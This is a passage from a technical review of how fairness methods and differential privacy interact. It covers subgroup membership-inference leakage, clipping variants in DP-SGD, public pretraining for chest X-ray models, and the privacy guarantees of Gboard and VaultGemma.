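| Method | How it works | Effect on subgroup leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Gives more weight to under-represented combinations of group and label | Small reductions for decision trees and neural networks |
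| Synthetic data | Balances the groups' outcomes with artificial records | Reductions on the bank marketing and COMPAS data, but increases for some neural networks |
| Disparate impact remover | Changes the input data so that they reveal less about group membership | Sometimes up, sometimes down |
| Reductions approach | Retrains under a fairness constraint | Largest reductions for random forests, poor results for single trees and neural networks |
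| Calibrated equalized odds | Adjusts the finished model's outputs | Close to guessing, but with large accuracy losses for some subgroups |

The reductions approach, which Chang and Shokri had used, again raised leakage on single decision trees but lowered it on random forests, which average many trees, so the constraint's effect can depend on the model. For all these methods, overall accuracy stayed within about three points of the original, while accuracy on individual subgroups changed by up to 33 points. None of the methods reliably removed the extra exposure of the smallest subgroups.

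Adding DP brought the attacks to within two points of guessing for most subgroups, but often greatly reduced accuracy. In one comparison on the bank marketing data, private random forests lost 55 points of accuracy on under-25s with the favourable outcome and 43 points on older people with that outcome, leaving accuracy below 5% for both groups. Accuracy rose for everyone else. The forests apparently predicted the unfavourable outcome for nearly everyone, which is correct for most people in this dataset. Such a model is useless, but it scores well on fairness measures because its error rates are almost equal for young and old.

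Moderate privacy could also leave a subgroup partly exposed. On COMPAS at ε = 3, one under-represented subgroup lost 29 to 49 points of accuracy, and its leakage stayed outside the two-point margin in four of the five versions tested. When DP is combined with the reductions approach, ε has to cover every round of retraining and the group error rates that guide it.

### Direct tests of worst-group training

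Group DRO doesn't require equal error rates, so results for fairness constraints may not carry over to it. In *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) attacked networks trained on average loss and networks trained with group DRO, and measured leakage for each group. The table shows how the worst group's accuracy and LiRA's success on the most exposed small group changed from ordinary training to group DRO.

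| Dataset | Accuracy, training records | Accuracy, new cases | Members identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50% → 94% | 34% → 78% | 30.9% → 31.1% |
| CelebA | 63% → 92% | 43% → 86% | 4.6% → 4.6% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 91% → 85% | 62% → 73% | 8.3% → 9.1% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 90% → 82% | 53% → 69% | 0.4% → 0.4% |

The false-positive rate was about 3% for Waterbirds, where the exposed group is very small, and 0.1% for the other datasets. None of the changes in leakage exceeded the uncertainty.

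On the law school data, nearly all the improvement had been on training records. Here, accuracy on new cases rose by at least as much as accuracy on training records, so the networks must have learned something general about the worst group from group DRO. Photographs of waterbirds on land share a useful pattern, the shape of the bird, which a network can learn from a few dozen images. Leakage still didn't fall, even where the gap between the two accuracies shrank, because LiRA can detect a record's effect on a network even when that effect is too small to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

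The test may understate how much group DRO leaks, because Zhang, Pang and Mauw trained all their shadow models to minimize average loss, even those used to attack group DRO models. Shadow models trained with group DRO would imitate the target better and might make the attack stronger. Zhang, Pang and Mauw also estimated that models memorized the small Waterbirds groups more under group DRO than under ordinary training.

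They also tested deep feature reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer on a sample with equal numbers from each group. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 78% and had little effect on leakage, probably because most memorization happens in earlier layers. The network had already memorized these groups to some extent during ordinary training. *FairDropout* (2025) gives further evidence of this. Switching off a few neurons was enough to change a network's answer on a minority-group training example. Switching off those neurons also reduced the worst group's training accuracy less than switching off the neurons most important to other examples did.

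CVaR seems to have had no comparable test, so the inference from fairness constraints to tail objectives is only partly tested. CVaR plausibly leaks more than group DRO, because the high-loss records it emphasizes include many outliers and labelling mistakes, which a model can often fit only by memorizing them, whereas the members of a named group may share a pattern. *Contextures* (2025) reports that CVaR training on COMPAS was unstable and less accurate than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst group, but the experiment didn't measure leakage.

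### When is the conflict real?

Giving a small group extra weight increases its members' influence on some models but not others. If a model is just the average of 1,000 records, each record has 1/1,000 of the influence on it. If 20 of those records come from the small group and the developer gives the group half of the total weight, each member's share rises to 1/40, 25 times as much. But if the model keeps a separate average for the small group, each member already has 1/20 of the influence on that average, and multiplying all 20 weights by the same factor doesn't change that share.

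Very flexible networks can resemble the model with separate averages, because they can fit a small group without doing worse on the others. On the sentence pairs, ordinary training already fitted 91% of the worst group's training records, so group DRO could add little memorization. A model with little flexibility can't memorize the group even when a constraint pushes it to. The conflict should therefore be sharpest for models of intermediate flexibility, which can memorize the group but don't already do so under ordinary training.

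Chang and Shokri found roughly this pattern when they varied the depth of the decision trees on the law school data. Deeper trees can make finer distinctions between records. For the worst-off subgroup, the constraint raised the attack's accuracy from 56% to 58% at depth 5, from 71% to 82% at depth 10, and from 87% to 96% at depth 15. The increase was largest at depth 10, although the attack was most accurate at depth 15.

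Equalizing error rates by making the model worse can even reduce leakage. On the synthetic data, Chang and Shokri also equalized error rates by adjusting a trained model's outputs. The attack's accuracy on the smallest subgroup fell from 64% to 55%. The model's accuracy on new cases hardly improved for that subgroup, and it fell from 85% to 48% for the comparison group.

More data can help with both fairness and privacy. In the same synthetic experiments, leakage for the smallest subgroup fell as the training set grew, even though the subgroup's share of the data didn't change. With more examples, a model is more likely to find a rule that works for the whole group.

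## Which remedies reduce the cost, and what do they give up?

Giving more weight to a small group's existing records, the obvious remedy when a developer can't easily get more, mostly fails under DP-SGD. The reason it fails also limits several better methods.

### Why extra weight cancels out

Suppose a developer uses a clipping bound C of 1 and a noise multiplier of 0.8, and gives rare records a weight of 10, as CVaR does at τ = 0.1. If the developer applies the weight before clipping, its effect depends on the gradient's original length.

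| Gradient length | Contribution without the weight | Contribution with a weight of 10 | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weight has its full effect only on gradients no longer than a tenth of C, which usually belong to records the model already fits. A record the model gets badly wrong tends to have a long gradient, on which the weight has no effect.

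If the developer applies the weight after clipping, a rare record can contribute up to 10, but the standard deviation of the noise has to rise from 0.8 to 8. The rare record's maximum contribution is still 1.25 times the noise in each coordinate. A common record still contributes at most 1, so its ratio to the noise falls from 1.25 to 0.125. Copying each rare record ten times doesn't help either, because one person then contributes ten clipped gradients.

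Xu, Du and Wu used weighting after clipping as a baseline in their digit experiment, where the training data had only 500 images of the digit 8. Weighting inversely to group size comes to about 11 for the 8s and 0.9 for the 2s. These weights reduced the accuracy loss from private training from 68 points to 15 on the 8s, but increased it from 7 points to 15 on the 2s and from 11 to 15 overall.

Even the improvement on the 8s probably came mostly from faster learning, since raising C to 5 for everyone, without weights, worked better on both digits.

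### A clipping bound for each group

The method that Xu, Du and Wu propose instead gives each group its own clipping bound. Each step of training works as follows:

1. For each group in the batch, count the records with gradients longer than a base bound C₀ and the records with shorter ones. Add noise to the counts.
2. Set the group's bound to C₀ · (1 + r), where r is the share of the group's gradients that are longer than C₀, divided by the same share for the whole batch.
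3. Clip each record's gradient to its group's bound.
4. Add noise in proportion to the largest bound.

If 90% of a group's gradients are longer than C₀ but only 45% of all gradients are, r is 2 and the group's bound is 3C₀. A typical group has an r of about 1 and a bound of about 2C₀.

In the digit experiment, the bound for the 8s rose to about 3. The loss fell from 68 points to 4 on the 8s and from 7 to 3 on the 2s. Part of this improvement came from higher bounds in general. With a uniform bound of 3, which needs about the same noise, the 8s lost 20 points and the 2s lost 2. The group-specific bounds therefore account for about 16 points of the improvement on the 8s. On the Dutch census sample with three times as many men as women, the method reduced the women's loss from 24 points to 4 and the men's from 9 to 3.

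The developer needs a group label for every training record, which the law may not allow. The method also divides privacy unequally. The noise is large enough to hide a gradient of length 3, so someone whose gradient has a maximum length of 2 gets a personal privacy bound of roughly two-thirds of ε, while people in the group whose gradients can reach length 3 get a bound of the full ε. The method therefore improves accuracy for the rare group but gives its members weaker privacy than everyone else.

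Estimating the counts used only about 0.01 of a total ε of 6.55, but the estimates for the rare group, images of the digit 8, must have been poor. An average batch contained 2.3 of these images, while the noise on each count had a standard deviation of 8, so one step's counts contained almost no information about the group. A developer with such a small group would have to pool counts over many steps or use more of the privacy budget to estimate them.

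### One scale for every gradient

Esipova and colleagues avoid the need for group labels by multiplying all gradients by the same factor, which preserves the direction of the combined step. They build on an existing algorithm that multiplies every gradient by C/Z, on the assumption that none is longer than a chosen length Z, and discards any that are. Since the discarded gradients often belong to small groups, Esipova and colleagues clip them to length C instead. They also adjust Z during training, using a noisy count of the gradients that are too long. This count is useful even with a lot of noise, so it adds almost nothing to ε.

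In the earlier example of nine common records and a rare one, clipping changed the sum of the gradients from (9, 9) to (9, 1). Scaling with Z = 9 instead gives (1, 1), which points in the original direction. It does this by reducing the common records' contribution from 9 to 1, while the rare record still contributes 1, as it did with clipping. The noise is the same in both cases, so the whole step is much shorter relative to the noise. A higher learning rate wouldn't change that, because it would enlarge both.

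The table shows accuracy in two of their experiments. In the first, 8s were about 1% of the digits and ε was 5.9. In the second, the model classified gender in CelebA photographs, people with glasses were the smaller group, and ε was 2.49.

| Method | Digit 8 | Digit 2 | With glasses | Without glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 84.3% | 98.0% | 89.7% | 95.8% |
| DP-SGD | 26.3% | 89.0% | 74.0% | 86.5% |
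| Group-specific clipping | 59.3% | 89.5% | 79.7% | 91.8% |
| Global scaling, long gradients discarded | 62.0% | 90.6% | 82.5% | 93.1% |
| Global scaling, long gradients clipped, Z adjusted | 65.5% | 92.0% | 84.5% | 94.2% |

The adjusted version did best for every group and narrowed the gaps between them without lowering accuracy for the larger groups. It also removed most of the error in direction but, as expected, increased the error in length.

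These comparisons probably exaggerate the benefit, because the DP-SGD baseline was weak and the remedies may add much less to a well-tuned one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov classified 77% of rare 8s correctly with ordinary DP-SGD, using the same clipping bound, noise multiplier and number of passes. That is better than any private method in the table, though their network was different and also did better without privacy. Group-specific clipping also did worse here than in its original experiment, with 59% accuracy on the 8s instead of about 89%.

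### Separate bounds for the body and the tail

A third way to change clipping is to give long gradients a higher bound without asking which group they come from. Sha, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Clip Body and Tail Separately*, start from evidence that gradients in deep learning are heavy-tailed, meaning that very long ones are much more common than a normal distribution would predict. A single low bound then removes a lot of information, and a single high one requires a lot of noise. Their method divides the gradients in three steps:

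1. Shorten or lengthen every gradient to length 1, and measure how much of it lies along k random directions drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution.
2. Add noise to these measurements, and treat the 5–10% of records with the highest results as the tail.
3. Clip the tail at ten times the bound for the other records (the body), and add noise to each part in proportion to its bound.

Step 2 uses part of the privacy budget. On a version of CIFAR-10 with uneven class sizes and a total ε of 8, allocating an ε of 2 or 4 to this step gave about the same accuracy, while allocating 6 lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

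On that dataset, the method raised accuracy from 58.0% with DP-SGD to 62.6%. On a similar version of ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 25.4% to 33.7%, compared with 39.9% for training without privacy. Sha and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it isn't clear whether the rare classes benefited.

The theory gives no reason to expect that they did. The proven bound is better than DP-SGD's for the body but the same for the tail. The problem with weighting after clipping also returns, because a tail record can contribute ten times as much but the noise added to its part is ten times as large. Both parts go into the same update, so that noise also obscures what the body's records contribute.

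It is also doubtful that the test finds the right records. On average, k random directions capture only k/d of a gradient's squared length, where d is the number of parameters. This fraction is 0.002 with 200 directions and 100,000 parameters. Sha and colleagues prove a limit on the measurement error, but at these sizes the limit is about 0.3 even before adding noise. Some of the method's success may therefore come from giving a higher bound to a fairly arbitrary tenth of the records.

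### Starting from a public model

A developer can train a network on public data without privacy protection, then fine-tune it on the private data with DP-SGD. The network already has useful features when fine-tuning starts, so it has less to learn from the private records than if the developer only changed the clipping, and it may no longer need to memorize rare cases.

Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, trained a network with 72 million parameters on 14 million ordinary photographs, then fine-tuned it with differential privacy on two sets of chest X-rays, CheXpert (224,000 images) and MIMIC-CXR (377,000). They also used very large batches, averaged the parameters over training steps and carefully tuned the amount of noise.

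| Dataset | AUC, no privacy | AUC, ε = 8 | AUC, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 90.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 81.1% | 79.5% | 76.4% |

Berrada and colleagues divided the MIMIC-CXR patients by combinations of age, sex and race, and measured how far each subgroup's AUC fell below the AUC for all patients. At ε = 8, these gaps were about the same as for models trained without privacy, whatever the size of the subgroup. They suggest that earlier work found large disparities because its private models were inaccurate, not because private training inherently causes them.

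This is the best evidence so far that a private model can treat demographic groups about as evenly as an ordinary one. But similar gaps in AUC don't guarantee similar gaps in accuracy or error rates. The gaps were averages over 20 training runs, and the difference between private and non-private models varied more in smaller subgroups, so the one model a hospital uses could still be worse for a small subgroup. Berrada and colleagues warn that a subgroup may need some minimum size before the result holds, and an age band in a collection of 377,000 X-rays is much larger than a subpopulation with one or two records.

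*Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) objects that most tests of this approach are too easy. A common test is to train on ImageNet and fine-tune privately on CIFAR-10, but every class in CIFAR-10 is also a class in ImageNet. CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the web, classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 correctly without using any CIFAR-10 training images, which amounts to ε = 0. High private accuracy on CIFAR-10 may therefore show only that the public data already covered the task. Sensitive data may be quite different from the public data. On PCam, a medical image task with two possible answers, another model trained on web data scored 59.6%, only slightly better than guessing.

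In a later version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues accept that the X-ray results count against their argument, since X-rays look nothing like everyday photographs. They add that Berrada and colleagues didn't compare the fine-tuned X-ray models with private models trained from scratch, so nobody can tell how much the public data helped.

Their other objection is that this approach doesn't protect people in the public data. GPT-2, an early language model, memorized the phone number of a man who had included it in a report to the government. A company could fine-tune GPT-2 on its customers' messages at ε = 0.1, and the fine-tuned model might still reveal his number. Part of the privacy risk has then moved from the customers to people who may never have agreed to the use of their data.

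### Groups that public data leave out

Xu and Chen tested what happens when public and private data differ. They trained networks without privacy on upright images, then fine-tuned them privately at ε = 3 on images rotated by a fixed angle. The table shows accuracy on rotated CIFAR-10 images for a small convolutional network and the larger ResNet-18.

| Rotation | Small network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
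| 0° | 70% | 91% |
| 22.5° | 59% | 66% |
| 45° | 51% | 43% |
| 67.5° | 49% | 37% |

The larger network was far better on upright images but worse once the rotation reached 45°, so a strong public model doesn't guarantee good results on different data.

Their theory for a two-layer network suggests a reason. In its bound on the loss after fine-tuning, the angle affects only the starting loss, which further training can reduce. But extra training steps require more noise to keep the same ε. If the angle is large enough, the starting loss can be higher than that of an untrained network, so using the public data does harm.

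However, Xu and Chen give no results for fine-tuning without privacy, so we can't tell how much of the drop was due to privacy. They also took the fine-tuning images from CIFAR-10's test set, which has only 10,000 images, and had to keep some for testing. Even without privacy, a network might struggle to adapt to a large rotation with so few examples.

X-rays may have caused so much less trouble than rotated photographs because there were more private records. Berrada and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of X-rays from which to learn whatever the public data lacked. A small group that is missing from the public data is more like the rotated images, since the model must learn the missing features from a few private records. The group may fare even worse, because its gradients compete with those of a majority that the public model already fits. Xu and Chen rotated every image, so their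 whole fine-tuning set favoured the new features.

Public datasets often underrepresent some populations. Xu and Chen cite an estimate that more than 45% of the images in ImageNet come from the United States and only 3% from China and India together. Public pretraining could therefore raise average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap for people the public data leave out. No experiment here tests that directly, so a developer would have to compare each group's accuracy with and without pretraining.

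A developer with no suitable public data can still reduce the effect of noise by training fewer parameters. Xu and Chen froze the least important parts of a network in stages during private training, with a pruning rate of 77%. Accuracy on MNIST at ε = 1 rose from 95.1% to 96.7%. Choosing what to freeze uses no extra privacy budget if it depends only on weights that the private training has already produced. The parameters that matter least overall might still matter for accuracy on a rare group, and Xu and Chen didn't report accuracy by group.

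### Unequal privacy budgets

Group-specific clipping gives people different amounts of privacy as a side effect. Other methods do so deliberately, such as individualized DP-SGD (Boenisch et al., 2023), which lets people have different levels of protection according to their preferences.

One way to do this is to give each person their own clipping bound. With the same noise for everyone, a person's privacy loss is roughly proportional to their bound. In a run where most people accept ε = 4, someone who wants ε = 1 would get a bound of C/4 instead of C. The others lose little if only a few people ask for this. But if all 400 members of a small group do, together they can influence the model no more than 100 people with the full bound could, so they gain privacy but the model becomes less accurate on cases like theirs.

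Alternatively, members of a rare group could accept a higher ε so that the model learns more from them. This would reduce the cost of a tail objective, but the people whose records are easiest to detect would give up the most protection.

A person's budget can itself be sensitive. If patients with a stigmatized diagnosis ask for strict protection more often than others, a list of everyone's choices would reveal something about their diagnoses. When the developer sets budgets by how unusual each record is, the budget practically labels the outliers. The developer has to keep such budgets secret or base them on information that is already public.

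The method of Asiaee and colleagues for synthetic data, which reduces the influence of outliers, deals with part of this problem. It has two stages:

1. Spend a tenth of ε on noisy counts of how often each value occurs in each column of the data. Score each record by how rare its values are.
2. Give full weight to records below a threshold and less weight to those above it. Release noisy weighted statistics, and generate artificial records from them.

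At a total ε of 4, the first stage uses 0.4 and the second 3.6. An outlier with a weight of 0.1 then has a personal bound of 0.4 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.76, while an ordinary record still has a bound of 4. The reduced weights require no extra noise, but the scoring does. It uses a tenth of the budget, so the second stage needs about 11% more noise, which affects everyone.

The noisy counts are safe to publish, but the scores aren't, because calculating a person's score requires that person's record. Anyone who saw the scores could pick out the outliers. The synthetic data keep their guarantee as long as the scores and weights stay secret.

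Measured protection improved only slightly. Asiaee and colleagues created a dataset of 6,000 records, 2% of them deliberate outliers, and attacked the synthetic data made from it. For the most unusual tenth of records at ε = 4, the attack's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.86. Assigning the same weights to records at random helped less, so the choice of which records get low weights matters. On real data, protection improved modestly for breast cancer records at higher ε, but not consistently for census or credit records.

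One likely reason is that the score is calculated from each column separately. Many people are 20 years old, and many have had a hip replacement, but few 20-year-olds have had one. A record like that would get an ordinary score and full weight. A score based on combinations of columns could identify it, but would use more of the budget.

Even where it works, the method reduces the weight of records that a tail objective may need to emphasize. Asiaee and colleagues acknowledge that outliers may belong to marginalized groups and that reducing their weight can make the synthetic data less accurate for those groups. They suggest treating the strength of the reduction as a policy choice.

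### More records from the tail

Collecting more tail records reduces the error without reducing the influence or privacy of anyone already in the data. In Mansouri's lower bound for convex training, four times as many tail records halve the sampling error and cut the error due to privacy to a quarter. A larger ε reduces only the error due to privacy.

Both parts of Xu and Chen's bound for neural networks also improve when a group's share of the data grows. They tested this with handwritten digits at ε = 3, using 3,000 training images of every digit except 5. The private network got 71% of 5s right with 100 training images of a 5, 93% with 500, 96% with 1,000, and 97% with 3,000. The first 400 extra images provided most of the benefit. They didn't include a non-private comparison, so the experiment can't separate the two kinds of error.

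When the groups are defined in advance, a developer can recruit more people from the smallest or worst-off ones. Worst-group risk doesn't depend on how large each group is, so changing the mix of the data doesn't change the objective. Targeted recruitment is harder with CVaR, because nobody knows beforehand whose records will be in the tail. Getting ten times as many tail records may mean collecting ten times as many records overall, almost all of them from people the model already serves well.

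New records also have to resemble the ones the model gets wrong. Adding a hundred patients with the same rare condition could turn a case the model had to memorize into a pattern it can learn, while adding a hundred patients who each have a different condition would increase the tail sample size but mostly create new singletons. For some conditions there are no more patients to find, and group privacy then limits what any private model can learn from the few records that exist.

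## What does this mean for systems in use?

Group privacy limits what a hospital can learn from five patients with the same rare condition. But in tests on real hospital data, the starting model and the tuning seem to have mattered at least as much as that limit. In systems such as Google's privately trained keyboard and language models, the same ε can give a person strong protection or very little, depending on whether it covers everything the person contributed or only one piece of it.

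### Hospital records and chest X-rays

In *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2020), Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues trained private models on 21,877 intensive-care stays and 112,120 chest X-rays. Their privacy guarantee covers one stay or one X-ray. With logistic regression at ε = 3.54, the AUC fell from 82% to 60% for predicting death and from 69% to 60% for predicting stays of more than three days. They attribute the larger drop to the rarity of deaths. That is plausible, but both models ended at 60%, so the larger drop also reflects the death model's higher starting AUC.

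On the X-rays, AUC fell from 84% to 49% at ε = 0.84, which is no better than guessing. At ε = 174,000, the definition of DP hardly restricts a model and gives no real protection, yet AUC was still only 51%. The failure must therefore have come from the clipping, the noise or the tuning.

Private training hardly changed the gaps between Black and white patients in intensive care, or between men and women on the X-rays, probably because the models had become so inaccurate for everyone. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore also estimated how much each group's training records helped or harmed predictions for test patients. Without privacy, the records of patients who had died helped most in predicting death, but at ε = 3.54 the survivors' records helped most. For Black test patients, private training changed the most helpful group from Black to white patients. This result is shaky, because Black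 patients' records still had the higher average influence on Black test patients (0.12, against −0.40 for white patients' records), and both averages are small compared with their standard deviations of 1.45 and 4.10.

Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) got much better results in a larger, more recent study, *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*. They used 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets, including the collection on which the earlier private models had failed. They fine-tuned the same network from five starting points to recognize five findings, such as pneumonia. The privacy guarantee again covers one X-ray. The table shows AUC averaged over the datasets. The worst subgroup is the one with the lowest AUC among men, women and three age bands.

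| Starting point | All patients, no privacy | All patients, ε ≤ 1 | Worst subgroup, ε ≤ 1 | Worst subgroup's loss from privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 63.9% | 52.1% | 49.8% | 11.4 points |
| Everyday photographs, with labels | 84.6% | 66.8% | 61.3% | 17.7 points |
| Web images, without labels | 85.7% | 73.2% | 66.3% | 15.6 points |
| Another hospital's X-rays | 87.1% | 82.1% | 78.2% | 5.9 points |
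| The same X-rays, with private pretraining | 84.4% | 77.2% | 69.7% | 9.3 points |

When training is not private, the choice among the pretrained networks hardly matters, but at ε ≤ 1, pretraining on X-rays instead of labelled photographs raises the worst subgroup's AUC by 17 points. The X-rays used for pretraining also belong to patients, however, and protecting them too, at ε = 7.93, lowers AUC by 4.9 points on average and by 8.5 points in the worst subgroup.

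A small gap between subgroups can be misleading. At ε ≤ 1, the network that started from random weights had the smallest gap between age bands, 3.6 points, because it performed little better than chance for all of them. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst subgroup's AUC alongside the gap.

None of this tests a rare condition. The worst subgroup was usually people aged 70 or over, who account for at least a quarter of the X-rays in at least three of the five datasets. The study couldn't examine race or ethnicity because the curated data don't record them. Few medical studies of DP report accuracy by subgroup, even by age or sex. The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) found almost no use of methods for improving fairness, such as reweighting subgroups, in this research.

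### Keyboards in large and small languages

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, uses small language models to suggest and correct words. Google trains them by federated learning, so the text stays on people's phones. Their differential privacy (DP) guarantees cover everything one device contributes, which is everything a person contributes if they use only one phone. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reported more than 30 models with these guarantees, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reported that by July 2025 all of Gboard's production language models trained on user data had DP guarantees, but it doesn't give their ε values.

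Languages with fewer users tend to get weaker privacy. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models that rank candidate words as someone types. They used the same noise multiplier for every language and at least 6,500 devices in each round of training. ε was 5.13 for Russian, with about 6.6 million devices, and 9.56 for Portuguese in Portugal, with about 0.8 million, even though the Portuguese model trained for only half as many rounds. Because fewer devices were available for Portuguese, each one took part up to seven times, compared with three for Russian.

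Pooling countries is one way around this. Google trained a Spanish model on users from several Latin American countries and reached ε = 0.994, the same as for Portuguese in Brazil. More than 12,000 devices took part in every round of the Brazilian training, and none could take part more than twice in 2,000 rounds. The pooled model improved typing in many of the Latin American countries, and Google launched it in five. Users in smaller countries get the privacy of a large population, but they share a model with people whose vocabulary may differ from theirs.

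On average, private training seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. In US English, Indian English and Brazilian Portuguese, the private models were about as accurate as the non-private networks they replaced. However, these results are averages for each language and country. Google's publications on these models report no results for dialects or for people who use unusual words, so the effect on the tail is unknown. It is worth measuring because the private model of Reddit posts described earlier mostly predicted very common words. Even if one person types a rare word a thousand times, the limit on each device's influence still applies, so the model can learn the word reliably only from many people.

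### What VaultGemma does not learn

VaultGemma is a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) give a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). A sequence may contain several short documents or part of a long one.

Sinha and McKenna (2025), announcing VaultGemma for Google, write that the model essentially won't learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but will generally learn one that appears in many. The benchmark results fit this. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of about the same size. On SocialIQA, which tests common sense about social situations, the scores were much closer, at 46.2% and 49.3%. The comparison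 is rough because the models differ in more than privacy, and because SocialIQA is multiple choice, which makes its answers easier to guess. Google published no results for VaultGemma by demographic group or by how rare a fact is.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked VaultGemma and other models to write encyclopedia articles on given topics, then measured the share of claims that the real Wikipedia article supported. On science topics, the share was 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.3% for a larger non-private Gemma model trained on the same mix of data. The older GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, although Wikipedia's articles on these topics didn't exist when it was trained. The automatic checker's judgments about whether the source supported a claim often differed from those of human annotators, so the exact percentages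 are uncertain.

They also measured how often a fact has to appear before a private model learns it. They taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without privacy noise, the model could recall facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even with 60 appearances.

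By group privacy, DP at ε = 13 allows 60 records to change a probability by a factor of up to e^780, so the obstacle was their DP-SGD setup, not DP itself. The experiment was also tiny, with 580 sentences stating 30 facts in each pass, whereas VaultGemma trained on batches of about 518,000 sequences. The exact thresholds probably don't carry over to large models, but the experiment suggests that a private model may need to see a fact far more often than the definition of DP requires.

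A user may not notice what a private model has failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues found that private models often generate false statements instead of leaving out facts they haven't learned. In their fine-tuning experiments, differential privacy spread the probability of the next word over more candidates, some of which lead to wrong answers.

### One record or one person?

VaultGemma's guarantee treats copies of the same text as separate sequences, and some documents appear up to seven times in its training data. To test for memorization, Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and found no case where it reproduced the next 50. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi repeated the test with 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma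 completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for a non-private Gemma model trained on the same mix of data.

This is consistent with the guarantee. At ε = 2, it allows five copies of a passage to change an output's probability by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. Someone whose phone number appears on fifty web pages therefore gets almost no formal protection. Diwan and colleagues also asked the model for the contact details of people with common first names, and 2 of 200 answers matched real people. They had no access to the training data and don't present the matches as proof of memorization.

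Patients can also contribute more than one record. The four X-ray datasets that identify patients average between 1.6 and 3.6 X-rays per person. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues state that their guarantee bounds the influence of each X-ray, not of each patient. At ε = 1 per X-ray, a patient with four X-rays has a combined bound of ε = 4. Ignoring δ, this raises the highest possible AUC of a membership attack from 0.73 to 0.98. People with serious or chronic illnesses probably have more scans, so a per-scan guarantee may be weakest for the patients whose records are already easiest to detect.

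Developers can address this by protecting each patient rather than each X-ray. To do so in DP-SGD, they sample all of a patient's X-rays together, combine their gradients and clip the result once. Sinha and McKenna also say that user-level protection would be better where developers can tell which data belong to which user. But under user-level protection, the same limit on influence applies to four X-rays of one patient as to one X-ray of another. If 1,000 X-rays of a rare condition come from 250 patients, the tail sample size that matters for privacy is 250.

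### Choosing what to train

Suppose a hospital has one record for each of 200,000 patients and wants a model that works for the 0.5% who have a particular condition. It chooses ε = 1. The tail has 1,000 records, so with all constants set to 1, the sampling error is 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. For a convex model with d weights, the privacy term derived earlier is √d/(ε × 1,000).

The hospital could take a network trained on public images, keep its features fixed and train only a last layer of 512 weights, which would make the privacy term about 0.02. If it fine-tuned ten million weights instead, the same formula would give 3.2. The table also includes two variations on the first option.

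| Design | Sampling error | Privacy term |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only, ε = 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Last layer only, ε = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Last layer only, ε = 1 per patient, 1,000 X-rays from 250 patients | 0.03 to 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Ten million weights, ε = 1 | 0.03 | 3.2 (no theorem applies) |

In the third row, the sampling error depends on how much new information a second X-ray of the same patient adds. With one record per patient, privacy adds more error than sampling does when the last layer is trained with ε below about 0.7.

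The theory covers only the last-layer designs, and only if the loss is convex and the features don't depend on the private records. The 3.2 in the last row therefore doesn't predict that fine-tuning will fail. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues fine-tuned 49.5 million weights on only 12,000 X-rays at ε ≤ 1. The formula for average loss would give a privacy term of about 0.6, yet the network pretrained on X-rays lost only 3.8 points of AUC. This may be because the gradients mostly lie in a few directions, so noise in the other directions does little harm.

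Their results still favour training fewer weights. Training only the last layer gave a higher AUC than fine-tuning the whole network in 10 of 12 comparisons, by 2.1 points on average over all 12. Low-rank adaptation, which trains the last layer and small matrices added to the network, did better in 11 of 12, by 4.3 points on average, so training the fewest weights isn't necessarily best.

The privacy term measures only the distance from the best possible last layer, so it also leaves out what the hospital loses by fixing the features. If the public network can't represent the signs of the condition, even the best last layer will do badly. Based on these numbers, the hospital would do well to start by training only the last layer, preferably on features learned from public X-rays, and train more weights only if accuracy on the condition stays low. To check, it has to measure that accuracy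 on a small group of patients.

### Checking a small group without exposing it

A model's accuracy figure is also computed from people's records, and the ε of the training run doesn't cover that computation. If a hospital reports that its model is right for 9 of 10 patients, and then for 9 of 9 after one withdraws, the two figures reveal that the model was wrong about that patient, much as the two sickle cell counts exposed Mr. X. If the model predicts one of two outcomes, anyone who can query it with the patient's details also learns that the true outcome is the one it didn't predict.

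The hospital can add Laplace noise to the figure. For a group with a fixed number m of patients, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/(mε).

| Patients in the test group | Noise at ε = 1 | Noise at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 points | 71 points |
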